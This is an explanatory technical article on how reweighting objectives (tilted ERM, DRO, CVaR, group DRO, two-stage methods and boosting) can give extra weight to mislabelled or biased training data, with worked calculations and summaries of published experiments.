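# When reweighting or tilting a training objective amplifies biased or corrupted data

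## What reweighting and tilting change in training

Reweighting gives some training examples or groups more influence on a model than others. Practitioners use it for fairness, so that a model works as well for small groups as for large ones, and for robustness, so that it keeps working when conditions change or the data contain errors. Tilting is a form of reweighting in which a single number sets how strongly an example's influence depends on the model's error on it. Reweighting helps only if the examples that gain influence are worth learning from. When labels are wrong or biased, the extra influence can go to the bad examples, and the model can end up worse than one from ordinary training.

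### Average loss and small groups

A loss measures how wrong a model's prediction is on one example. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when the model is confident and wrong. Training combines the losses on all the examples into one number, usually their average, and looks for the model parameters that minimise it. Minimising the average is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it gives each of the N examples a weight of 1/N.

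Equal weight per example means that a group's weight is its share of the data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call the consequence representation disparity: the average loss is low, yet some group with a small share has a high one. Their example is a speech recogniser that works well overall and badly for minority accents. They add that badly served users tend to leave, which shrinks the group's share of the next training set and raises its loss again. (Their term for this loop, "disparity amplification", describes a fault of ERM itself and has nothing to do with bad labels.)

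In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) combined photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with water and land backgrounds. They mostly matched bird to background, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. If the loss on each of those 56 images rose by 1, the average loss would rise by about 0.012. A network trained with ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where it did worst.

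Low weight is only part of the explanation in that case. The network was large enough to fit all the training images, including the rare ones, and its errors came on new images of the same rare kind. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameters, so the network could no longer fit every example and had to fit some at the expense of others. Because ERM minimizes the average loss, the network could keep 97.6% training accuracy overall while accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7%.

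### The tilted objective

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replaced the plain average with a tilted one, and the same researchers extended the theory in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2023). Their objective is

tilted loss = (1/t) × log( mean of exp(t × loss) )

where t, the tilt, is any real number other than zero. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters at each step. Under ERM the gradient is the plain average of the gradients from the individual examples. Under the tilted objective it is a weighted average, in which

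weight of an example = exp(t × its loss) ÷ sum of exp(t × loss) over all examples.

If three examples each have a loss of 0.2 and a fourth has a loss of 2.2, ERM gives each a quarter of the weight. Tilting with t = 1 gives the fourth example 71% of the weight, t = 2 gives it 95%, and t = −1 gives it 4%. The weights change after each training step because updating the parameters changes the losses. With positive t, an example therefore keeps its extra weight only while its loss stays high relative to the others.

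As t approaches zero, the weights become equal and the objective becomes ERM. As t goes to plus infinity, the objective approaches the largest single loss in the data, so training depends only on the worst-fitted example. As t goes to minus infinity, it approaches the smallest single loss. Moderate negative values of t give less weight to examples the model fits badly, which makes negative tilt a possible remedy for outliers. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for that use.

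The effect of a given t depends on the scale of the losses, so a value that worked on one problem doesn't show what will work on another. Two examples whose losses differ by d have weights in the ratio exp(t × d). With t = 2, a difference of half a point gives the example with the higher loss 2.7 times the weight of the other, while a difference of five points gives it about 22,000 times the weight. In their experiments, Li and colleagues used t = 0.1 to even out accuracy across 23 sensor devices and t = 200 to nearly equalize the losses of two education groups in a credit dataset. In both cases they applied the same formula to the losses of whole groups instead of single examples.

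### What a larger tilt buys, and at what price

Li and colleagues proved in the 2020 paper that as positive t grows, the largest loss in the training data cannot rise and the average loss cannot fall. Both follow from a more general result about models trained with different tilts t and compared by their s-tilted loss, where s is fixed. As t increases, this loss does not rise while t is below s, and does not fall once t is above s. When s goes to infinity, the s-tilted loss becomes the largest loss. Every finite t is below that limit, so raising t cannot raise the largest loss. When s goes to zero, the s-tilted loss becomes the average loss, and every positive t is above that limit, so raising t cannot lower the average.

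The proof covers generalised linear models, including logistic regression and linear regression with squared loss, under some technical conditions on the minima. It does not cover neural networks, for which Li and colleagues offer experiments instead. A more important limit for corrupted data is that the theorem concerns losses on the recorded training labels, whether or not they are correct. If the example with the largest loss is mislabelled, as it often will be, a larger t still lowers that loss but worsens the average fit to the other examples.

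### Related objectives

Positive tilt belongs to a wider family of methods called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimise the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. The worst reweighting shifts weight to the examples where the model currently does badly. Li and colleagues restate the tilted loss in these terms, as the highest value the weighted loss can reach after subtracting a penalty for departing from equal weights. The penalty is multiplied by 1/t, so a large t makes it small. Other DRO methods impose a hard limit instead of a penalty.

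The limit on how far the opponent's weights may stray can be very loose. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to protect every group above some minimum share without knowing who belonged to which group. They calculated that for a minimum share a, the limit must be (1/a − 1) squared in chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions. This is 16 for groups of at least 20% and 361 for groups of at least 5%. Sagawa and colleagues warn that broad limits can produce overly pessimistic models, fitted to worst cases that would never occur.

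CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, is a DRO objective that averages the loss over only the fraction alpha of examples with the highest loss. It limits each example to at most 1/alpha times its ERM weight. With alpha at 0.1, the worst tenth of the data gets ten times its usual weight and the rest gets zero. Setting alpha to 1 gives back ERM. As with tilting, the model's losses determine which examples are in the worst fraction, and these examples change during training.

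Group DRO applies the same idea to known groups. Training minimises the average loss of the group where that loss is currently highest, and every example within a group counts equally. The method needs a group label for every training example, which can be expensive to collect. It also needs a model that cannot fit every training example. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on the bird images, with the strong parameter penalty, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on new images from 21.3% under ERM to 84.6%. On a dataset of celebrity faces, with the standard, weak penalty, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either method.

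A two-stage method trains one model, collects the examples it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight in a second training. The best-known is *Just Train Twice* (2021), whose first stage is ordinary ERM with some regularisation. The method needs no group labels on the training data because, as *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes it, the first model's mistakes are treated as a sign that an example belongs to a neglected group. But a mistake can also mean that the label is wrong. The method chooses which examples to upweight before the second training begins, whereas tilting recomputes its weights at every step.

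Fairness constraints keep the average loss as the objective but restrict which models are acceptable. Equalised odds, for instance, requires a classifier to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group, as measured against the recorded labels. Training then minimises the average loss among models that meet this condition or come within a set tolerance of it. In practice this often amounts to reweighting, because a common way to enforce a constraint is to increase the weight on certain errors in certain groups until the rates match.

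### Kinds of bad data

What these objectives do with bad data depends on how the data are bad, and "noise" is too loose a word for it.

Label noise is symmetric when every label is equally likely to be flipped. Researchers like it because it is easy to inject by giving random labels to a chosen fraction of a clean dataset. Errors in real annotation are rarely spread so evenly. Noise is group-dependent when the error rate differs by group, say 5% for one and 25% for another. The groups need not be demographic. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators, of whom 20 always labelled correctly and 80 labelled at random, so the errors were random but all came from identifiable annotators.

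Label bias is systematic error against one group, such as recording qualified members as unqualified. Unlike group-dependent noise, whose random flips partly offset one another, biased labels all err in the same direction, so a model can learn them as if they were a real pattern.

Outliers are examples far from the rest in their features, labels or both. They may be errors or rare but genuine cases, and you can't tell which from the loss alone. They can shift an average enormously. In one regression on California house prices, Li and colleagues multiplied the features of 5% of the training examples by 100 and their target values by 10,000, which raised the test error of ERM from 0.766 to 239.

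Corruption deliberately chosen for its effect can defeat methods that cope well with random errors, because the bad points may form a consistent structure. When Li and colleagues arranged 40% of the points in a synthetic regression this way, even negative tilt gave a high error on the clean points, although it had withstood random noise at every level they tried. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives error guarantees for DRO when the training data contain outliers.

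### What amplification means

Li and colleagues end their 2023 paper by cautioning that if the people using a dataset do not understand it well, a wrongly tuned t in their method could have the unintended effect of "magnifying the impact of biased/corrupted data" compared with ERM. They give this one sentence in the discussion section and do not specify how wrong the tuning must be or which kinds of corruption are dangerous. The questions here are when this happens, how large the effect is, and what someone choosing an objective can do about it beforehand.

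"Magnifying the impact" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

- **Extra weight.** The bad examples carry more weight in training than they would under ERM. This is a fact about the weights and can be checked during training, if one knows which examples are bad.
- **A steeper fall.** Performance drops further than ERM's does when the same noise enters the data. Measuring it takes four models: each objective trained on clean and on corrupted data.
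- **A worse result.** On the corrupted data, the model from the modified objective ends up worse than the one from ERM. For someone who has only the corrupted data and must pick an objective, this is the comparison that counts.

An experiment in the 2023 paper shows how much these can differ. It uses a two-class problem on HIV-1 data, subsampled so that the common class outnumbers the rare one by 20 to 1. Li and colleagues trained each objective once on clean labels and once after randomly reshuffling the labels of 30% of the examples. The figures are percentage accuracy on the rare class.

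| Objective | Clean labels | 30% reshuffled | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.3 | 24.0 | 26.3 |
| CVaR | 62.1 | 25.2 | 36.9 |
| Robustly regularised risk (a form of DRO) | 62.2 | 5.1 | 57.1 |
| Focal loss (stresses hard examples) | 80.6 | 56.5 | 24.1 |

CVaR fell more steeply than ERM, but the noise only erased its earlier advantage. The two finished 1.2 points apart, which is within measurement error. Robustly regularised risk also fell more steeply than ERM, going from 12 points ahead of it to 19 behind. Focal loss, which also emphasises examples the model finds hard, fell slightly less than ERM and finished more than 30 points ahead of it.

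The table has no column for extra weight because the experiment did not record how much weight the mislabelled examples received. Reshuffling 30% of the labels also affected the classes unevenly. Because the classes are so unequal in size, a rare example that draws a new label from the shuffled pool will nearly always draw the common one. About 29% of the rare class, which reweighting is supposed to help, would end up mislabelled, compared with 1% to 2% of the common class.

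## How weight moves onto mislabelled examples

A model that has learned the true pattern in its data gives a wrong label low probability, and the more confident the model is, the higher its loss on that label. With the usual log loss, the loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If a classifier gives a 95% probability that a photograph shows a landbird, the loss is 0.05 when the recorded label is "landbird" and 3.0 when an annotator wrote "waterbird" by mistake. At 99%, the losses are 0.01 and 4.6, so improving the model makes the wrong label stand out more.

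A correctly labelled example can have the same loss of 3.0, because loss measures how far the model and the label disagree, regardless of which is wrong. For example, a classifier that relies on backgrounds may be 95% sure that a waterbird standing on land is a landbird. The label is correct, and reweighting ought to favour this photograph.

As Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, methods for noisy labels usually treat low-loss examples as correctly labelled and learn mainly from them. Methods for neglected groups instead treat high-loss examples as informative and give them more weight. Neither approach is reliable when the data has both problems. For a two-class problem with a linear model and randomly flipped labels, Oh and colleagues proved that wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than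 in the data as a whole, but no more common than average among the examples about which the model is most uncertain.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) describes the same difficulty in DRO. If the worst-case reweighting can put more weight on any set of high-loss points, it cannot distinguish a rare but real group from unrelated mislabelled examples. The paper therefore restricts which sets can gain weight.

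### Weight shares under tilting and CVaR

Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong, that each mislabelled example has a loss of 3.0, and that every other example has a loss of 0.1. Under the tilted objective the mislabelled examples together hold this share of the weight:

0.05 × exp(3.0t) ÷ [0.05 × exp(3.0t) + 0.95 × exp(0.1t)]

| Tilt t | Share at losses of 3.0 and 0.1 | Share once confidence has adjusted |
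|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | close to 0% |
| 0 (ERM) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 49% | 19% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% |

The middle column is calculated from the formula. At t = 1, a mislabelled example weighs 18 times as much as a correct one. Correct examples outnumber mislabelled ones 19 to 1, so the two groups have nearly equal total weight. At t = 2, a mislabelled example weighs 330 times as much as a correct one, and the correct labels have almost no effect on training.

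Those shares hold only until the next training step. Where the process settles depends on what the model is able to change. The right-hand column takes a simple case: two classes, evenly spread errors, and a model that knows the true pattern and can adjust only its confidence. If the model gives the wrong class probability q on every example, the tilted loss is lowest when

q ÷ (1 − q) = (0.05 ÷ 0.95)^(1/(1 + t))

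and at that point the mislabelled examples' share of the weight equals q. With t = 1 the model ends up 81% confident, where ERM would have left it 95% confident. Li and colleagues prove a related tendency for generalised linear models with positive t: a slightly larger t leads to a solution at which the weights, computed with the old t, are more even.

In this simple case q stays below one half however large t becomes, so the model loses confidence but its decisions don't change. Accuracy falls when the model is too simple to lower its confidence evenly and has to get some examples wrong to fit others, or when it is large enough to fit individual wrong labels.

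CVaR puts all its weight on the fraction alpha of examples with the largest losses. If the 5% of examples that are mislabelled have the largest losses and alpha is at least 5%, they all fall into this fraction and receive 5%/alpha of the weight. That is 25% at alpha = 20%, 50% at alpha = 10%, and 100% at alpha = 5%. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *DORO* that the worst portion of the training data contains a higher density of outliers than the whole.

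People usually choose a small alpha to protect a small group, which makes this worse. Zhai and colleagues show that when alpha equals the population share of the smallest group, the CVaR loss is at least as high as the loss of any group, so reducing the CVaR loss limits how high any group's loss can be. Someone who wants to protect a group that makes up 5% of the population would therefore set alpha to 5%. If 5% of labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples could then receive all the weight and the group none. The CVaR loss would still be an upper bound on the group's loss, but it would be computed entirely from mislabelled examples.

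### The error set of a two-stage method

A two-stage method collects the first model's mistakes in an error set, so we can count the mislabelled examples in it. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples in two classes, with 5% of them from a minority group, and 10% of all labels are flipped at random. Suppose also, as these methods assume, that the first model predicts the true class for every majority example and the wrong class for every minority example. An example enters the error set when the prediction differs from the recorded label.

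| Examples | Number | In the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct label | 8,550 | no |
| Majority, flipped label | 950 | yes |
| Minority, correct label | 450 | yes |
| Minority, flipped label | 50 | no |

The 50 minority examples with flipped labels are not in the error set because their wrong labels match the model's wrong predictions. Of the 1,400 examples in the set, 68% are majority examples with wrong labels and 32% are the correctly labelled minority examples that the method is meant to find.

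With a noise rate n and a minority share m, the error set contains mislabelled majority examples in proportion to n(1 − m) and correctly labelled minority examples in proportion to m(1 − n). The nm terms cancel when the two are compared, so **mislabelled examples outnumber the intended minority examples whenever the noise rate exceeds the minority share**. In the bird images from the previous section, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so mislabelled examples would outnumber them at any noise rate above 1.2%.

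The rule assumes two classes, the same flip rate in every group, and a first model that has not fitted any of the flipped labels. It also assumes that this model is always right on the majority and always wrong on the minority, but that is easy to relax. If the model instead gets the *true* label wrong on some fraction of the data, in whatever group, then by the same algebra the error set is mostly noise whenever the noise rate is higher than that fraction.

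The threshold changes when the minority and majority have different flip rates. If annotators mislabel a quarter of the minority examples, only 375 correctly labelled ones can enter the error set. A flip rate of 4% in the majority is then enough for its mislabelled examples to outnumber them.

A better first model can therefore produce a worse error set. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain that training the first model with a noise-robust loss does not solve the problem. Such a model avoids fitting the wrong labels, so its predictions differ from them and the mislabelled examples enter the error set. They add that SELF makes the problem worse by keeping only the highest-loss members of the error set, which are the most likely to be mislabelled.

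The second training then multiplies the weight of every example on the list. If the multiplier is 20, the correctly labelled minority examples rise from 4.5% of the total weight to 25%, as intended, but the wrong labels rise from 10% to 52%. Within the majority group, wrong labels now outweigh correct ones by 19,000 to 8,550. The true pattern matches 48% of the labels by weight, while a rule that always predicts the opposite of the first model matches 77%. In the majority group, wrong labels outweigh correct ones at any multiplier above 9 when noise is 10%, above 19 when it is 5%, and above 99 when it is 1%.

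### A floor under a group's loss

Group DRO does not pick out individual examples, so scattered errors can't attract weight one by one. They matter when one group has more of them than another. If annotators flip 20% of a group's labels at random, no model can predict which ones they flipped, and the best it can do is give the recorded label's likelier value a probability of 80%. Its average log loss on the group is then

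−0.8 × log(0.8) − 0.2 × log(0.2) = 0.50

in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. Flips of 10% put the floor at 0.33, and flips of 5% at 0.20. Only memorising the wrong labels would take the training loss any lower.

Once the other groups' losses are below 0.50, group DRO trains on the noisy group, even when the model has nothing more to learn from it. A clean group's loss can then rise to 0.50 without increasing the objective, and at that loss the model gives the right answer a probability of only about 61%.

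Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested almost exactly this case. They generated two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, all following the same rule, and flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. They then trained a linear classifier for 400 passes. Group DRO trained only on the noisy group. On clean test data, its worst-group loss averaged 0.35, against 0.25 for their own method, which picks the group whose training most reduces the loss of all groups together. A similar experiment with handwritten digits and a deep network showed the same trend.

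The three groups shared one rule, so fitting even the noisy group would give roughly the right classifier, which would have limited the damage. The comparison is also with a rival method rather than ERM, so it shows that bad data received extra weight but not whether ERM would have done better.

A group's lowest achievable loss can be high for reasons other than wrong labels. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, study patients who have had different combinations of medical tests, some of which predict the outcome less well than others. They argue that comparing groups by raw loss is informative only when the groups could reach equal losses, so they compare each group's loss with an estimate of the lowest loss that group could reach. Subtracting this estimate would make no difference under ERM, because it changes the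 average loss by a constant, but it matters when the weights depend on which group looks worst.

Label bias does not always set a floor on a group's loss. If it affects every qualified member of the group, the wrong labels are perfectly predictable. The group's loss is then high only while the model still follows the true pattern, and group DRO lowers it by training the model to reproduce the biased labels.

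### Boosting as a precedent

Researchers met this problem in the 1990s with boosting, which trains many simple classifiers one after another and combines them into a weighted vote. After each round, AdaBoost, the best-known version, raises the weight of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong. Its weights follow the tilting formula with t = 1 if an example's loss is defined as the amount by which the current vote goes against its label.

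Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared AdaBoost and bagging with a single decision tree. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data, without regard to earlier mistakes. Dietterich mislabelled a random fraction of the examples in nine datasets and counted the datasets on which each method did significantly better or worse than the single tree.

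| Wrong labels | AdaBoost: better / worse / tied | Bagging: better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 / 0 / 3 | 4 / 0 / 5 |
| 5% | 3 / 3 / 3 | 6 / 0 / 3 |
| 10% | 2 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 0 / 4 |
| 20% | 3 / 6 / 0 | 7 / 0 / 2 |

Dietterich warns that the statistical test behind these counts produces somewhat too many false positives, but the reversal is large. Bagging also combines votes from many trees, and its relative performance improved as the noise increased, so the problem comes from the reweighting rather than the voting.

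Dietterich also measured the weights directly, which few later studies do. In a dataset of 2,800 training examples, the 560 (20%) with wrong labels quickly came to hold half of the total weight and kept it. A classifier that had learned the true pattern perfectly would then have a weighted error of 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the individual trees trained on that dataset had error rates near 45%.

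Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that increasing weights more gently is not enough to make a booster robust to random label noise. Later boosters had taken this approach, amid suspicion that AdaBoost's exponential weights were too aggressive. The theorem concerns a booster's potential, which is the penalty it assigns to each example according to how far the vote favours the example's label. It covers every smooth convex potential that never rises as the vote improves, still slopes downwards at a tied vote, and tends to zero. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the potentials behind AdaBoost and two gentler successors, MadaBoost and LogitBoost, as examples. For any such potential, and any noise rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset that the booster can learn perfectly from clean labels, but on which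 random label flips make it misclassify half of the examples. Neither stopping early nor fixing a limit on the voting weights in advance prevents this.

The dataset has two features and only four examples, all in the positive class:

- one "large-margin" example at (1, 0)
- two "penalisers" at (g, −g), where g is a small number
- one "puller" at (g, 5g)

The booster scores a point as a × (first feature) + b × (second feature) and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The first feature alone is enough to classify all four examples correctly. But the penalty on the noisy, flipped copies of the large-margin example grows with a, which keeps a small. The other three examples then have scores close to zero and contribute heavily to the total penalty. Raising b reduces that penalty, because each unit of b adds 5g to the puller's score and subtracts only 2g from the two penalisers'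 combined score. The minimum can therefore lie where b is larger than a, which gives both penalisers negative scores.

With the logistic penalty, 10% noise and g = 0.02, the best values are about a = 2.5 and b = 9.3, and two of the four examples are misclassified. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) examined a larger version of the problem and found that mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers had relatively large weights, while each penaliser had a small one. On such data with 10% of labels flipped, Long and Servedio found average training errors of 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. A majority vote of the features would have been wrong only on the examples with flipped labels.

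The theorem shows that a simple model trained with a convex loss may have to give up accuracy on correctly labelled examples to reduce its losses on mislabelled ones, however mild the weighting. It is often taken as proof that reweighting works badly on noisy data, but it applies to ERM too, because minimising the logistic penalty over fixed features is ordinary logistic regression, which is ERM. It therefore cannot show that reweighting does worse than ERM. The evidence that AdaBoost's reweighting does worse than training without it comes from experiments such as Dietterich's.

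The failure also depends on the form of the model. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute it to the restriction to linear combinations, not to the convex losses or the algorithms. Long and Servedio had already noted that a model free to take any form could give all errors the same penalty by being equally unsure everywhere, as in the simple tilting case above. They also point to boosters that build branching programs instead of linear votes and provably tolerate random label flips. Another option is to use a non-convex loss, so that the penalty stops growing for examples the model seems unlikely to classify correctly. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) offers experimental evidence for one such method, BrownBoost.

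### Memorisation and the fading of fixed weights

These mechanisms rely on wrong labels keeping a high loss, which may not happen in a large neural network because it can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Oh and colleagues describe the network as fitting the correctly labelled examples first and only later reducing the loss on the others. In between, the mislabelled examples have a higher loss, so any objective that weights examples by their loss gives them extra weight. By the end of training, the losses might be 0.05 on wrong labels and 0.01 on correct ones. If 5% of the data is mislabelled, tilting with t = 2 then gives those examples 5.4% of the weight.

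A small share of the weight on mislabelled examples at the end of training is therefore not reassuring, because the network may already have learned the errors. Upweighting can speed this up. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports that methods that upweight arbitrary high-loss points force the model to memorise the mislabelled ones. In group DRO, memorising the wrong labels lets the training loss fall below the minimum that label noise would otherwise impose. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that when one group has much more label noise than the rest, either the model severely overfits the noise or the groups' losses remain unequal.

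Weights fixed in advance do not depend on the loss, but they can still give mislabelled examples more influence. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 common and 100 rare examples, and annotators mislabel 1% of the common ones as rare. If training gives the two labelled classes equal total weight, the share of the weight on those 20 mislabelled examples rises from about 1% to about 8%.

But in long training of a large network, fixed weights can lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on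 a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same loss of effect on the same images.

When a model can classify every training example correctly, it can always reduce the log loss further by scaling up its scores. The loss on a well-fitted example shrinks roughly as exp(−score), so multiplying its weight by 256 is equivalent to lowering its score by log(256), or about 5.5. That matters when scores are around 5 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. For linear models, earlier theory shows that the boundary approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally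 explain how the effect of the weights fades. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the argument to weights that change during training but eventually settle.

As the weights lose their effect, any amplification relative to ERM fades, although the network has still memorised the wrong labels, as it would have under ERM. The benefit to neglected groups also fades, so practitioners intervene to preserve the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored part of it, while dropout, another regulariser, did not. Early stopping also preserves it, since the weights matter most at the start of training. The penalty and early stopping both keep the network from fitting every label, so losses on wrong labels stay high. Group DRO needed a strong penalty to help on the bird images, and two-stage methods need a first model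 that still makes mistakes. These methods can therefore help a neglected group largely under the same conditions in which wrong labels attract weight.

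## What happened in experiments with corrupted labels

Experiments on corrupted labels usually record accuracy, not the weights given to examples. They can therefore show that a method's accuracy falls more steeply than ERM's or ends up lower, but they seldom show that the method gave corrupted examples extra weight. Showing either difference in accuracy requires an ERM model trained on the same corrupted data, and several detailed comparisons lack one.

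### Noise and imbalance together

The HIV-1 experiment includes ERM and methods designed to cope with noise. Li and colleagues ran the experiment with common-to-rare class ratios of 4 to 1 and 20 to 1. At 4 to 1, reshuffling 30% of the labels mislabels about 24% of the rare class and 6% of the common one. The figures are percentage accuracy on the rare class.

| Objective | 4 to 1, clean | 4 to 1, noisy | 20 to 1, clean | 20 to 1, noisy |
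|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.2 | 65.6 | 50.3 | 24.0 |
| CVaR | 84.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 25.2 |
| Robustly regularised risk | 84.4 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 5.1 |
| Focal loss | 83.4 | 63.8 | 80.6 | 56.5 |
| Generalised cross-entropy (plays down badly fitted examples) | 82.2 | 73.2 | 50.3 | 32.4 |
| HAR (adapts regularisation to rare and noisy examples) | 84.2 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 80.0 |
| Hierarchical tilt, by example and class | 84.0 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 77.8 |
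| Hierarchical tilt, by annotator and class | 84.4 | 84.6 | 83.4 | 80.6 |

With the milder imbalance, reweighting had little to fix, and on clean labels CVaR, robustly regularised risk and focal loss beat ERM by only one or two points. Label noise lowered their scores by 19 to 21 points and ERM's by 17, leaving all three slightly below ERM. These final gaps are 0.5 to 2.2 points, with standard errors of around one point, so no single gap is convincing, though all three favour ERM.

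At 20 to 1, focal loss stayed ahead of ERM because it had gained so much on clean labels. Whether an objective ends up below ERM therefore depends on both how much it gains on clean labels and how much it loses to noise. Robustly regularised risk finished far below ERM on the rare class and also had lower overall accuracy, at 79.2% against 83.1%.

HAR and the two versions of hierarchical tilting, which combines a positive tilt at one level with a negative tilt at another, lost at most six points to noise. At 4 to 1, their accuracy on the rare class rose but their overall accuracy fell, from 93.6% to 91.5% in HAR's case, so they were predicting the rare class more often and getting more of the common class wrong. The annotator version also had an easier problem, because Li and colleagues simulated ten annotators, three of whom labelled at random, and gave the method each label's annotator.

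None of these rows includes a positive tilt on individual examples, the setting that worries people most. Li and colleagues plot that case in a synthetic regression with random outliers, where both ERM and positive tilt fit the corrupted points, while t = −2 fits the clean ones. In the corrupted house-price regression, test error was 239 with ERM and 0.753 with t = −2.

### Removing and adding errors in COMPAS

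Zhai and colleagues tested whether errors already present in a dataset were harming DRO. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. CVaR and chi-squared DRO, which limits the reweighting by the chi-squared divergence, both had lower average accuracy than ERM and lower accuracy in the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. The DRO models' accuracy also jumped up and down from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next.

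They then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 records were gone. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. Finally, they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. ERM changed only slightly, while both DRO methods lost much of their accuracy and stability.

The flipping experiment shows a steeper fall and includes ERM trained on the same data for comparison. The removal experiment is weaker evidence, because the "outliers" were the records with the highest loss. The best models on this dataset are right about 69% of the time, so most of the 1,000 removed records may have been correct records of people whose behavior the model predicted wrongly. Removing hard cases would help any objective that concentrates on them, even if every label were right. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure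 may remove valid records and miss real outliers.

The DORO paper also compares the methods on larger datasets without adding any noise. The task in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, is to recognise blond hair. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. DORO ignores a small fraction of the examples, those with the highest loss, before applying a DRO objective. The figures are worst-group accuracy.

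| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | Chi-squared DRO | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 67.2 |

On COMPAS, DRO does slightly worse, by more than the margin of error. On CivilComments, ERM and the two plain DRO methods are too close to separate. On CelebA, CVaR beat ERM by more than 12 points in worst-group accuracy, although its average accuracy was lower, at 82.8% against 95.0%. Any labelling errors in CelebA did not cancel the worst-group benefit. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports a similar gap on CelebA, 64.7% for CVaR against 46.9% for ERM, and a smaller one on the bird images, 75.5% against 71.0%.

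Lower accuracy than ERM does not prove that the labels are bad, either. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also tests the methods on satellite images taken after the period covered by the training data. With no noise added, CVaR, *Just Train Twice* and group DRO reached 51.5% to 52.1% average accuracy, compared with 53.3% for ERM. Removing or adding label errors, as Zhai and colleagues did, is therefore more informative than a single comparison on one dataset.

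Their DRO results also depend on stopping training at a good epoch. For each method, they kept the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known groups. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs was 11.5 points for CVaR and 0.7 for ERM. For worst-group accuracy, it was 21.5 points for CVaR and 8.6 for ERM. DORO reduced CVaR's standard deviation to 4.0 points for average accuracy and 16.8 for worst-group accuracy. Training with CVaR for a fixed number of epochs could easily produce a much worse model than the one reported in the table.

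### Rising noise on birds and faces

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, randomly flipped increasing shares of the training labels, up to 30%, in the bird images and in CelebA, and measured worst-group accuracy on the test images.

| Method | Birds: 0 / 10 / 20 / 30% noise | Faces: 0 / 10 / 20 / 30% noise |
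|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 / 72.9 / 54.3 / 52.2 | 89.3 / 66.9 / 59.5 / 54.8 |
| AFR | 88.3 / 58.7 / 61.2 / 52.9 | 80.9 / 69.4 / 67.7 / 58.8 |
| kNN-RAD | 91.0 / 82.4 / 74.7 / 68.9 | 83.9 / 80.0 / 78.1 / 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 / 89.4 / 87.9 / 85.3 | 90.4 / 87.6 / 82.8 / 78.2 |

AFR trains a network with ERM and then retrains its last layer, which turns learned features into a prediction, with extra weight on badly fitted examples. kNN-RAD corrects labels by a vote among similar examples before a two-stage method retrains the last layer. POTER, the study's new method, weights training examples by how closely they resemble a clean reference set.

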